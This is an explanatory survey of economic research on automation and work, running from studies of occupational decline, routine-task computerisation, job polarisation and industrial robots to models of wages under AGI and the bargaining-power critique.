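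Modern tax and payroll records track people's earnings every year, so they can show losses that a comparison of two censuses would miss. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2023) followed Swedish workers who were aged 25 to 36 in 1985. It compared those whose occupations later shrank sharply with those whose occupations did not, adjusting for education, earlier earnings and measures of ability.

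Occupational decline reduced average total earnings between 1986 and 2013 by 2–5%, or about half a year's to one and a half years' pay. People who had been among the worst paid in their occupation lost 8–11%, or two to three years' pay. They earned less when they had jobs, worked for fewer years, and spent more time unemployed or retraining.

The averages are smaller than many people would expect when an occupation disappears, partly because these workers were young enough in 1985 to change course and partly because the study includes declines from every cause, many of them slow. But losing three years' pay is serious for someone at the bottom of a shrinking occupation.

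In *Automatic Reaction* (2019), Bessen and three co-authors studied a faster change, within single firms. They used Dutch records from 2000 to 2016 to identify years in which a firm's spending on automation jumped to at least three times its usual level. They compared workers at those firms with workers at firms whose jump came several years later, because firms that never automate may differ in many other ways.

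After the jump, existing workers were more likely to leave and spent more days without work. Over five years they lost about a tenth of one year's earnings, or roughly 2% of what they would have earned in that time. Their daily wages hardly changed. Benefits replaced only part of the loss, and older workers and those who had been with the firm longest lost more.

Both studies start with people who already had jobs, so neither can measure the loss to someone a firm would have hired if it had not automated. Most of the adjustment in bootmaking took this form. German manufacturers similarly adjusted to robots largely by hiring fewer young people, and researchers watch young workers for early effects of AI because firms may respond to it in the same way.

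### Skills that belong to one job

Experienced workers lose more than newcomers when their tasks are automated, because part of their skill is useful only for those tasks. A telephone operator could use her manners and arithmetic in another job, but no other employer wanted her knowledge of the switchboard.

A simple example shows how losing an occupation affects earnings at different ages. Suppose everyone starts at $30,000 a year and gains $1,000 for each year in the same occupation, up to $45,000 after 15 years. Careers last 40 years. A machine then eliminates one occupation, and everyone in it starts again in another at $30,000.

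| Years of experience | Loss in the first year | Loss over the rest of the career | Share of remaining earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| 5 | $5,000 | $65,000 | 4% |
| 15 | $15,000 | $120,000 | 11% |
| 35 | $15,000 | $65,000 | 29% |

A newcomer loses nothing, while someone in mid-career loses the most money because regaining the old wage takes 15 years. Someone close to retirement loses less in total but the largest share of their remaining earnings, and has little reason to spend years learning a new trade. This may be why cutovers were more likely to push operators over 25 out of work than younger ones, though the wish to marry or raise children also mattered in that period.

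The example assumes that no experience carries over. If an operator becomes a typist and keeps half the value of her experience, her first-year loss is half as large. The example also assumes that another occupation is hiring at $30,000. If many displaced people apply for the same jobs, the starting wage falls, and newcomers lose as well.

People kept taking up hand weaving as pay fell, which made the loss worse for everyone already in the trade.

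### Who loses most

The studies disagree about age and even more about pay. In the telephone study and the Dutch study, older workers lose most. Feigenbaum and Gross note that Humlum likewise found that losses from industrial robots fell mainly on older displaced workers. But in the earlier version of their paper, they wrote that research on declining occupations generally finds larger losses among younger or less skilled workers.

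Some of this comes from who is in the data. The Swedish study includes nobody who was over 36 at the start, so it cannot be used to compare people in mid-career with people near retirement. The telephone study has few women over 40, and its older group begins at 26. "Older" therefore means different things in different studies. Age may also matter less than time in the job, since a woman of 30 who had spent ten years at a switchboard may have had more to lose than a man of 50 who had changed jobs often.

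Studies disagree about whether lower-paid or higher-paid workers are more vulnerable. In Sweden, the lowest-paid members of a declining occupation lost most. *Technology and Labor Displacement*, by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), found that the best-paid could be especially vulnerable in the United States. Like *New Frontiers*, by Autor and colleagues, it compared patents with descriptions of work to separate automating inventions from augmenting ones, but it matched the results to individual earnings records.

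Inventions that replaced workers' tasks reduced earnings for all groups of workers. Inventions that complemented workers raised employment and total pay in the occupation, but older and highly paid people already in it still tended to lose earnings. Kogan and colleagues explain this by saying that some skills are specific to one generation of technology. A draughtsman who is the best in the office with pen and paper loses that advantage when the office switches to design software, and a new graduate who learned the software at college has the advantage instead.

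The two results are compatible if they describe different changes. When an occupation survives but its tools change, the people most skilled in the old method have the most to lose. When an occupation shrinks, employers choose whom to keep, and the least productive are likely to go first. Swedish law also generally requires firms to dismiss their most recent recruits first, which may have shifted losses away from experienced workers. Neither study tests this explanation directly, which would require comparing people of the same rank and age in occupations that shrank and in occupations that only changed their tools.

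## Computers, robots and work that follows rules

Power looms, sewing machines and telephone switches each replaced people in one trade. Computers can take over some tasks in thousands of occupations at once because they can carry out any procedure that somebody can write down. Autor and colleagues (2003) trace the idea of a machine that follows stored instructions to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by reading holes punched in cards. One silk portrait of Jacquard took more than 10,000 cards. Computers and Jacquard looms both repeat instructions quickly and accurately, but somebody has to specify in advance what they should do in every situation.

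### Which tasks have rules

Autor and colleagues call a task routine if it follows explicit rules, even if it takes training, as balancing a ledger does. Cleaning a cluttered room takes little training but isn't routine, because nobody has written down every step. They quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell".

One hypothesis is that computers replace people in routine tasks and help people solve problems and communicate. For instance, a lawyer who can search case law in minutes does better legal research.

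| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Handling information | Record-keeping, calculation: computers replace people | Diagnosis, persuasion, management: computers help people |
| Physical work | Sorting, repetitive assembly: machines replace people | Cleaning, truck driving: little effect either way |

These categories reflect what computers could do at the time. Autor and colleagues also described driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting as non-routine, and machines now do both.

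They express the hypothesis as a formula for output, Q:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Here R is routine work done by people, C is routine work done by computers, N is non-routine work and β is the weight of non-routine work in production. R and C are added together because people and computers can do the same routine tasks. An employer therefore won't pay a person more for routine work than it would cost to have a computer do it. If computing gets 1% cheaper, pay for a unit of routine work falls by 1%, and pay for non-routine work rises by 1/β percent relative to pay for routine work.

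Suppose β is one half, and routine and non-routine work each pay $5 a unit. If the price of computing then halves, pay for routine work falls to $2.50 a unit and pay for non-routine work rises to $10. The three workers below can each do four units of routine work an hour but differ in how much non-routine work they could do instead.

| Non-routine units per hour | Hourly pay before | Hourly pay after |
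|---|---|---|
| 3 | $20, routine | $30, non-routine |
| 1 | $20, routine | $10, either |
| 0.5 | $20, routine | $10, routine |

All three workers start in the same job at the same pay. The one who could earn nearly as much elsewhere gains from computers, and the other two lose half their income. Real pay in routine jobs has not fallen this consistently, perhaps because automation sometimes leaves workers with the more expert part of the job, as Autor and Thompson argue.

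### American work from 1960 to 1998

If the hypothesis is right, computers should have spread fastest where there was most routine work to replace. Autor and colleagues used the government's job ratings to calculate how much of each industry's work was routine in 1960, before computers were common. They then compared 140 industries by how many of their workers used computers in 1997. An industry whose routine share was ten percentage points higher in 1960 ranked about 19 places higher on a 100-place scale of computer use. The routine share explains only a tenth of the variation between industries.

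They also measured how the mix of work changed. Each measure below covers one kind of task, averages 50 in 1960, and rises as people move into occupations that use more of it.

| Kind of task | Change, 1970–1998 |
|---|---|
| Non-routine: directing and planning | +11.5 |
| Non-routine: mathematical reasoning | +6.8 |
| Routine: physical work | −4.3 |
| Routine: handling information | −8.7 |

Both kinds of routine work grew in the 1960s and began to decline at about the time businesses started investing heavily in computers. Most of the decline happened within industries, and it was larger in those that adopted more computers. These industries were not yet changing in this way in the 1960s, which makes it less likely that computers merely followed an existing trend.

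The result depends somewhat on the choice of ratings. When Autor and colleagues replaced each rating with a combination of four related ones, the link between computers and routine information work was clear only in the 1990s. With the combined ratings, non-routine communication was already growing faster during the 1960s in industries that later adopted computers.

In industries that computerised, people with the same level of education moved towards non-routine work, especially those who had finished high school or had some college education. The change therefore did not come only from employers hiring more graduates.

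Tasks changed within occupations too. In 1976 a government careers guide described secretaries as people who mostly typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. By 2000 the same guide listed training new staff and doing research on the internet among their duties. To see whether this was typical, Autor and colleagues compared the ratings that government examiners gave the same occupations in 1977 and 1991. Occupations that adopted more computers moved away from routine information work and towards reasoning and managing. Routine physical work showed no such pattern.

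To judge the size of these changes, Autor and colleagues converted them into demand for graduates, because occupations with more non-routine work employ more graduates. They estimate that the task model explains 60% of the growth in demand for graduates relative to other workers between 1970 and 1998. According to the study's abstract, changes within occupations account for almost half of that effect. In the detailed calculation, which covers the 1980s and 1990s, they account for almost 40% of the computer contribution.

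The estimate of how much computers raised demand for graduates by changing work within occupations is less secure than the finding that jobs like the secretary's changed. The calculation implies that computers alone would have raised graduates' share of employment by 3.7 percentage points a decade from 1980 to 1998, with changes within occupations contributing 1.5 points. But all the task changes that the examiners and the census recorded, whatever their cause, imply a rise of only 2.5 points a decade. The recorded changes within occupations added nothing on balance, because gains in some tasks offset losses in others. If only movement between occupations is counted, computers explain 20–25% of the growth in demand for graduates over the whole period from 1970.

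### Growth at the top and the bottom

Bookkeeping and skilled factory work are routine, but they have paid better than cleaning and shelf-filling because they require precision, while cleaning and shelf-filling require coordination that nearly everyone has. Goos and Manning (2004) pointed out in *Lousy and Lovely Jobs* that the hypothesis that computers replace routine work therefore predicts not only rising demand for skill but also job polarisation, in which employment grows at both ends of the pay scale and shrinks in the middle.

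In the United States in 1983, 63% of workers in the middle third of the pay scale had jobs with above-average amounts of routine information work, a larger share than in the best-paid or worst-paid third. In the best-paid third, 88% had jobs with above-average mathematical reasoning, compared with 17% in the worst-paid third.

Goos and Manning ranked British occupations by their median pay in the 1970s and followed employment in them until 1999. Employment grew strongly in the best-paid fifth, grew less in the worst-paid tenth and fell in between, where clerical and skilled factory jobs were declining. Three of the ten fastest-growing occupations were low-paid. Counting hours instead of people gave much the same result, even though many of the new low-paid jobs were part-time. The pattern also held for men alone, so it did not come only from women entering low-paid work.

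The published version of Goos and Manning's *Lousy and lovely jobs* (2007) estimates that the shift in employment from middle-paid jobs to high- and low-paid ones explains about half of the increase in the pay gap between a worker in the middle and one a tenth of the way from the top. The estimate for the gap between the middle and a worker a tenth of the way from the bottom is about a third of the increase.

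If demand for Britain's low-paid jobs was rising relative to demand for middling jobs, as the hypothesis implies, their relative pay should have risen too, but it fell. Displaced clerks and factory workers may have held pay down by competing for these jobs, as in the ripple effects described earlier. Policy may also have contributed, since Britain had no national minimum wage until 1999, and in 1993 the government abolished most of the councils that had set minimum pay in low-wage trades.

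Goos, Manning and Salomons (2011), in *Explaining Job Polarization*, looked for the same pattern across 16 European countries between 1993 and 2006. They divided 21 broad occupations into eight high-paid, nine middling and four low-paid. Employment in low-paid occupations grew relative to middling ones in every country, and employment in high-paid occupations did so in every country except Portugal. The countries had very different unions, tax systems and wage rules, so a shared cause such as computers is more plausible than a national one.

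Offshoring was another possible shared cause. Goos and colleagues compared occupations by how routine their tasks were and how easily employers could move the work abroad. Routine work mattered more, though offshoring also contributed. Changes in how countries set wages explained little of the shift in jobs. The 2014 version of *Explaining Job Polarization*, by Goos, Manning and Salomons, extended the period to 2010 and found that routine work and offshoring together could explain much of the polarisation.

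They also estimated how much consumers' response to lower prices softened the effect. They illustrate this with an example from the economist Paul Krugman, in which every hamburger needs one bun and one patty. If a machine halves the labour needed to make a patty, hamburgers get cheaper and people buy more of them. Bakers then have more work even though nothing has changed in baking, and fewer patty-makers lose their jobs than if sales had stayed the same. In the European data, routine industries kept some jobs in this way, though not enough to prevent polarisation.

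In *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013), David Autor and David Dorn found that service work in the United States, such as food preparation, cleaning and personal care, grew from about 13% of the hours worked by people without a college degree in 1980 to about 20% in 2005. Local areas that started with more routine work adopted more computers, and more of their less-educated workers then moved into services. Pay in low-paid service jobs rose there, unlike in Britain.

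Autor and Dorn explain the growth of low-paid service work with a model in which factories and offices use routine labour and services use manual labour. As computers make goods cheaper, people can afford more of everything. If they don't treat cheap goods as a replacement for services such as haircuts and meals out, they spend part of what they save on these services, which computers can't provide. Low-paid work can therefore grow without new inventions in that work.

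### Where the routine workers went

An occupation can shrink without many people leaving it, as bootmaking and telephone operating did, and routine jobs declined in a similar way. In *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014) tracked how often Americans moved into and out of routine work. Changes in how often young people made these moves contributed most to the decline. Shifts in the population's age and education explained little of it, so young people were behaving differently from earlier young people of the same background.

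According to a summary on VoxEU, a site where economists describe their research, workers became much less likely to enter routine jobs, and what they did instead varied between groups of workers.

| Group | Where they tended to go |
|---|---|
| Women, and people with more education | Better-paid non-routine office and professional work |
| Men, and people with less education, mostly from blue-collar work | Other routine jobs such as clerical work, or lower-paid manual work |

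The second row shows how a decline can continue without an obvious rise in unemployment. A man who left a factory for an office job was still doing routine work, and software could later take over part of that job too.

According to Cortes, in *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs*, men who stayed in routine jobs had slower long-run pay growth than men who left, including those who left for less skilled manual work. The men who chose to leave may have had better prospects anyway, so the comparison is good evidence that routine work became a poor career but weaker evidence that any given man would have gained by quitting.

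Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu found in later work that men with little education and women with a moderate amount accounted for much of the decline in routine employment. The same groups accounted for a large part of the growth in low-paid manual work and in the number of people without jobs. Some of the adjustment therefore consisted of people leaving work, and counts of workers by occupation don't include them.

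### Who lost pay

In the 1960s and 1970s, hourly pay in the United States rose by 1.5–2% a year at every level of education. Between 1980 and 2016, graduates' pay kept rising, while pay for men who had not gone beyond high school stagnated and at times fell. Acemoglu and colleagues tried to measure how much of this divergence came from the automation of routine tasks.

For each of their 500 groups of workers, they estimated the share of tasks lost to automation by adding up, across industries,

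(share of the group's pay earned in the industry) × (how concentrated the group is in the industry's routine jobs) × (percentage fall in the industry's labour share caused by automation)

One estimate of how much automation cut each industry's labour share uses the industry's adoption of robots, specialised machinery and specialised software, which together explain half of the differences between industries in how far labour shares fell. If automation cut the labour share in one industry by 20%, and a group of men was one and a half times as concentrated in its routine jobs as the average worker, automation would have taken 30% of the group's tasks there. If the men earned half their pay in that industry and half in industries with no automation, they would have lost 15% of their tasks overall.

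American workers lost 19% of their tasks on average. Groups without a college degree typically lost 20–30%, while graduates lost few. A 10% loss of tasks went with a 12% fall in relative pay and an 8.2% fall in hours worked per person. As Acemoglu and colleagues adjust for other influences, the estimated fall in pay ranges from 12% to 17%, while the estimated fall in hours varies much more, from 8% to 26%.

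These comparisons show only that some groups did worse than others. To find out whether anyone became poorer in absolute terms, Acemoglu and colleagues also accounted for the gains from cheaper production and the competition between displaced workers and other groups. Their estimates of how automation changed real hourly pay between 1980 and 2016 are as follows.

| Education | Change in pay due to automation |
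|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | −8.1% |
| High school only | −4.3% |
| College degree | +17.6% |
| Postgraduate degree | +22.9% |

The losses in the first two rows would have been about twice as large if displaced workers had been unable to take on other groups' tasks. The next table compares automation with the other changes in the model.

| Change | Share of wage differences between groups explained | Effect on average pay |
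|---|---|---|
| Automation | 55% | +4.4% |
| New tasks | 9% | +7.1% |
| Higher productivity across whole industries | 7% | +15.4% |
| Higher markups | 1% | −3.9% |

Over 36 years, automation changed the distribution of pay more than any other factor in the table, yet it raised average pay by only about 0.1% a year. That estimate depends on Acemoglu and colleagues' assumption that automating a task saves 30% of its cost. They took the figure from studies of factory robots and applied it to software and other machines as well. In their model, the gain in average pay is proportional to the saving, so a saving of 15% would roughly halve the gain and one of 60% would double it.

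The comparison with better tools is less sensitive to this assumption. Suppose a technology raises the economy's total productivity by 1%. If it does so by automating the work of people who did not finish high school, their pay falls by about 22% and college graduates' pay rises by 8%. If it instead makes the same people more productive at everything they do, both groups' pay rises by about 2%. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore doubt that technology that simply favours skilled workers could have produced the pay gaps seen since 1980.

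### Two puzzles in the estimates

Acemoglu and colleagues point out two results that their model can't explain. One, which they call the missing technology puzzle, concerns demand for graduates. The number of graduates grew enormously after 1980, which should have lowered their relative pay. Their relative pay rose instead, so demand must have grown by much more than wages alone suggest.

A technology can explain much of the rise in graduates' relative pay but a much smaller share of the rise in demand for them, as an invented example shows. Suppose graduates' pay rises by 20% relative to other workers' while their relative number rises by 80%, and each 1.6% increase in number normally lowers relative pay by 1%. The extra graduates would have cut relative pay by about 50%, so demand must have raised it by about 70%. A technology that raised relative pay by 10% would explain half of the change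 in pay but only a seventh of the change in demand.

In the estimates, automation explains 14.5% of the shift in demand, everything else in the model explains less than 4%, and the remaining 82% is unexplained. The 55% figure therefore holds for the wage changes that happened, but it does not mean that economists understand most of the shift in demand.

The other puzzle, called the incidence puzzle, is that the measured losses are larger than the model can explain. When demand for a group's work falls, the effect should be split between lower pay and fewer hours. With standard values for how employers and workers respond, a group that loses 10% of its tasks should have its pay fall by at most 10% and its hours by at most 5%. The estimates centre on about 12.5% for pay and 14% for hours.

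Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that both puzzles come from assuming that labour markets are competitive. If automation removed jobs that paid more than workers could earn elsewhere, those workers would lose more pay than they would in a competitive market, and they might be unable to find work at the going wage. This conjecture brings bargaining power into research that began with the study of computers.

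### Industrial robots

The effects of robots on work are easier to isolate than those of computers because robots are easy to count and have one main use, handling things in factories. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They had no local robot counts, so they predicted the number of robots in each place from its industries. If carmakers add 20 robots for every thousand workers, a town with a tenth of its workers in car plants should gain about two per thousand, and a town with no car plants should gain none.

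This comparison could mislead if American firms bought robots because their industry was already in trouble for other reasons. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore measured each industry's use of robots in European countries that had adopted them earlier. A European carmaker is unlikely to buy robots because of trouble in Michigan's car industry. The places most exposed to robots had also not been following different trends before 1990.

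Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers in a US area lowered the share of its population in work by about 0.4 percentage points and pay by about 0.8%, compared with other areas. They estimate smaller national effects of 0.2 percentage points and 0.42%, or about 3.3 jobs lost per robot, because some of the benefits, such as cheaper cars, reach people who live far from the factories using robots. The local estimates come directly from the data, but the national ones also depend on assumptions about how areas trade with each other.

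American firms added roughly one robot per thousand workers in this period, so the total loss was about 400,000 jobs. Robots hurt workers in the places that had them, but there were far too few to explain the changes in pay across the country.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Wolfgang Dauth and three co-authors, used a similar method for Germany from 1994 to 2014. Germany had many more robots per worker than the United States. An earlier version estimated that each robot removed about two manufacturing jobs, or 275,000 in total, close to a quarter of the decline in German manufacturing employment. New service jobs in the same places fully made up for these losses.

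| | United States, 1990–2007 | Germany, 1994–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | Fell | Fell |
| Total employment | Fell | No clear change |
| Who adjusted | Mostly blue-collar workers | Mostly young people entering work |

German workers already in the factories became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a new and better job in the same plant. Young people bore most of the adjustment, since firms hired fewer of them and more went to university instead of vocational training.

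Several differences between the countries might explain this. German employees elect works councils, which can bargain with managers over dismissals and retraining, so an employer there has more reason to move a welder to another job. German manufacturers were also exporting more, and Germany makes many of its own robots. The studies can't show which difference mattered, because each compares places within one country, which share the same national institutions.

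International evidence is more favourable than the American evidence. In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They found that robots raised productivity and had no clear effect on total employment, though they reduced low-skilled workers' share of it.

Studies of individual firms often find job gains. *Robots and Firms* (Koch et al., 2021) found that Spanish manufacturers that bought robots increased their output by 20–25% within four years and their employment by about 10%, while firms that did not buy them lost jobs. Restrepo reports that most such studies find that sales and employment grow at firms that automate, while the labour share falls.

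Firms that adopt robots take some of their new customers from rivals. A study of French manufacturers by Acemoglu, Restrepo and Claire Lelarge found that only 598 of more than 55,000 firms adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but those firms accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment. These firms hired more people while their competitors cut more jobs than the adopters added, and employment fell in the industries that adopted more robots.

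### Bargaining power as the explanation

Some economists think this research focuses on the wrong cause. *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, published in March 2024 by the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank that campaigns for better pay and stronger unions, argued that technology had little to do with slow wage growth. Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer, who wrote it, blame deliberate policy choices that gave employers more power over ordinary workers, and they call technology a distraction from those choices.

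Their argument starts from how employers and workers divide what they produce. A worker who could easily find another job, or who belongs to a union, can hold out for more pay. Several changes since the late 1970s made this harder to do. The share of American employees in unions fell from 20% in 1983 to 10% in 2023. Congress left the federal minimum wage at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990, while prices rose by nearly half. The Federal Reserve accepted higher unemployment to keep inflation down, which left more people competing for each job. Trade agreements exposed factory workers to competition from low-wage countries.

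The best evidence for this view is timing. Computers became cheaper and more powerful every year, so if they drove inequality, it should have grown fairly steadily. Instead, the gap between middle and low pay widened sharply in the 1980s, when the minimum wage was losing value, and then largely stopped widening. David Card and John DiNardo made this objection in 2002, noting that wage inequality had stabilised in the 1990s although computers kept improving.

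Wage trends in the late 1990s are particularly hard to explain by technology. Firms were investing heavily in computers and productivity was growing fast, yet low-paid workers saw some of their best wage growth in decades. Unemployment had fallen to about 4%, and employers had to raise pay to find staff. Low-paid workers' wages also grew fastest in the tight labour market after the pandemic, even though software was at least as good as before.

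A similar objection is that output per worker grew slowly for most of the period since the 1970s. It should have grown unusually fast if machines had been taking over work at an unusual rate.

The timing of factory job losses also suggests that trade was a cause. American manufacturing employed between about 17 and 20 million people from the late 1960s until 2000, and then lost nearly six million jobs in ten years. Robots spread gradually throughout, while Chinese imports surged after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Acemoglu, Autor and three co-authors estimated in 2016 that competition from China eliminated 2.0–2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, several times the estimated loss from robots.

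Economists who emphasise automation can fairly reply that the minimum wage can't explain why highly paid workers pulled away from those in the middle, a gap that kept growing after the 1980s. It may also explain less about inequality among lower-paid workers than it appears to, since Autor, Alan Manning and Christopher Smith found in 2016 that it reduced that inequality by substantially less than earlier estimates had suggested.

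Productivity would also grow slowly if firms were adopting so-so technologies, which save them little money. Acemoglu and colleagues report estimates consistent with this explanation. They also report that earlier estimates by Acemoglu and Restrepo changed little after accounting for minimum wages, union coverage, offshoring and Chinese imports.

Goos and colleagues found that wage-setting institutions in Europe did little to shrink the middle of the job market. This is unsurprising, since middle-paid jobs disappeared under both strong and weak unions. The European evidence only helps explain which jobs employers offered, whereas Bivens and Zipperer are mainly concerned with what those jobs paid.

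Comparisons between groups would also miss a loss of bargaining power that hurt every worker equally. Acemoglu and colleagues' results show some sign of such a loss. The changes in their model should together have raised average real pay by about 23% between 1980 and 2016, but after adjusting for the changing make-up of the workforce, it rose by only about 5%. They suggest that forces outside a competitive market may have held pay down.

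Task automation is the more convincing explanation for which jobs shrank and which workers fell behind, while lost bargaining power is the more convincing one for why overall pay grew so slowly and why the lowest-paid lost ground in the 1980s. Their separate contributions are harder to measure because each affects the other. Higher union pay gives employers more reason to automate, and unions have less bargaining power when machines could replace their members. If a plant installed robots after its union lost a strike, one set of studies would count the change as automation and the other as lost bargaining power.

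## When machines can also do the new tasks

The children of American farmers found work in factories and offices, and young women who could no longer become telephone operators became typists and waitresses. These moves were possible because other employers had tasks that people did better than machines, or at least more cheaply. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks raise the labour share only because people do them. If a machine can do a new task as soon as somebody invents it, the task adds to output but creates no jobs.

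Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do every task a person can. Economists use it as a limiting case to see what the task model predicts when no task needs a person. The case is relevant even if AGI is far off, because wages in the model start falling well before machines can do everything.

### Running out of human tasks

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up numbers in a spreadsheet takes very little, and walking over uneven ground takes a lot. As computing gets cheaper, machines can do tasks that need more of it.

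Korinek and Suh give a reason why new tasks might not help workers. A task such as teaching economics consists of many small mental operations, including planning a lecture, recalling a theory and noticing that a student looks confused. They argue that innovation only recombines these operations, so machines that can do all of them can do any new job. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, was new, but people had always set goals, written instructions and judged the results. The argument holds only if the set of human abilities is fixed and machines can also combine the operations.

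To see what happens to pay, let m be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of machinery and L the number of workers. Suppose machines and people are equally productive at any task both can do, σ is 0.5 and L is 1. Then output and the wage are

Y = 1 / (m²/K + (1−m)²)

W = Y² × (1−m)²

These formulas hold as long as K/L is greater than m/(1−m), meaning that each machine task gets more machine time than each human task gets labour. When K/L is lower, there are too few human tasks to employ everyone. Some people then have to work alongside machines on tasks that machines can do, and the wage falls to what a unit of machinery earns, which is 1 here.

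| Share of tasks machines can do | Output with 4 units of machinery per worker | Wage with 4 units | Wage with 9 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.52 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 3.24 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With four units of machinery per worker, the wage peaks when machines can do a little over half of the tasks. It falls back to its starting level when they can do 80%, although a fifth of the tasks still need a person. With nine units, the wage starts to fall later because the remaining human tasks support more machine work.

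### A race between automation and investment

Wages in this model therefore depend on whether firms add machinery faster than machines take over tasks. Korinek and Suh work out how fast wages grow in the long run if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. With their parameter values, wages grow by 2% a year when that rate is 1%. Faster automation raises wage growth until the rate reaches 9%. Above that, investment can't keep up with automation, and at 15% wages grow by only 6% a year. Above 18%, wages fall to the level of machine earnings and stay there.

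The limits are this high because Korinek and Suh assume that machinery is productive enough for its stock to grow 18% a year in the long run. No large economy has come close to that rate. If the stock could grow only 4% a year, the same formulas would give a turning point of 2%, and wage growth would end at 4%.

They also simulate four possible futures.

| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
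|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise with output, by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

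In the baseline AGI scenario, output grows by 18% a year after wages collapse. In the last scenario, wages recover because firms invest in enough machinery to make the tasks that still need people scarce again.

Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) attributes the differences between the scenarios to how complex the hardest human tasks are and how fast AI improves. Nobody can measure that complexity in advance, so the simulations show what could happen under each assumption, not which is likely.

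Resources in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, worsen the outlook for workers. When Korinek and Suh add such a resource to their model, with a tenth of all income going to it, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labor stops being scarce after about 25. The fixed resource limits how much machinery is worth building, while automation continues. This version of the model leaves out other technological progress, which would raise wages.

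Society could also choose to keep some work for people. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, and find that enough jobs of this kind would let wages keep growing even if machines could do everything. Slowing automation would also raise wages, but with growing losses in output.

### What people earn when computers can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do every kind of work if they have enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council for the AI company Anthropic. He divides work into bottleneck work, which growth depends on, and supplementary work. Producing energy and food is probably bottleneck work, while live performance and hospitality may be supplementary, because the economy could keep growing without more of them.

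He concludes that computers eventually do all bottleneck work, even if people are relatively better at some of it. This seems to contradict David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which implies that two parties both gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively well. An invented example shows why the principle doesn't protect wages here. In an hour, a computer can translate 100 pages or direct a robot through one care visit, while a person can translate five pages or make half a visit.

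While computers are scarce, they translate and people make care visits. As computers become more plentiful, translations become abundant and people mainly want more care visits. Eventually it becomes profitable to use some computers for visits. From then on, a person who makes half a visit saves half an hour of computer time, so nobody will pay the person more than that time is worth. If an hour of computing earns $40, the person earns $20 for the half visit.

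That wage stays at $20 no matter how many computers the economy has, because computing still has other valuable uses. But wages would fall from a third of all income with one computer per worker to 0.5% with 100 computers per worker. The same limit applies to supplementary work, because firms would automate it too if it paid more than the computing would cost.

Restrepo also proves that workers' total pay in this world is at least as high as in an economy without computing. If it were lower, a group of workers could leave, produce things the old way and earn more. This is consistent with the collapse in Korinek and Suh, which is a fall from peak wages. In the wage table, pay is 1 with no automation, much higher at the peak, when production still depended on workers' labor, and 1 again with full automation. Restrepo's guarantee only keeps pay from falling below its level without computing.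 Today's workers already earn more than that, so their pay could still fall. The guarantee also covers total pay, so some groups can lose, and it weakens if the old way of producing has to compete with AI for land and energy.

The path to the limit can be smooth or abrupt. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a task only once the worker costs more than the computing, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful but firms don't know how to automate a task, they automate it as soon as somebody works out how. Workers who still have a task that machines can't do then earn large premiums, which they lose suddenly when their last such task is automated.

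Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹, equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If AI needed as much computing as a brain does, computing power would be the obstacle for decades, which would make a smooth path likelier. But the estimate of world capacity dates from 2023, and AI systems can do many tasks without reproducing a whole brain, so the figures are weak evidence for that path.

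### Workers and horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people's role in production would shrink, as the role of farm horses had when tractors arrived. For most of the nineteenth century, better equipment had made horses more useful because they pulled the new reapers and improved ploughs. Tractors then took over the pulling, and horses had no other useful skill. Demand for horses therefore rose and then collapsed, much like pay in the wage table.

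Korinek's arguments are reasons to think AI might displace people as the tractor displaced horses. A power loom could only weave, so weavers' children could take up other occupations, but a machine that can do most mental operations could do the work in those occupations too. Speed is the other concern. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. If occupations shrink faster than their members retire, people lose their jobs in mid-career.

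The comparison fails because people, unlike horses, own land, homes and shares, and can vote to tax the owners of machines. Taxing them may be hard, because governments rely heavily on taxing pay. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) modelled the 27 European Union countries with machines taking over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. Output grew by 12%, but at unchanged tax rates government deficits rose by nearly 1% of GDP if public services expanded to meet demand. Deficits rose because income moved from wages to capital, which is taxed more lightly.

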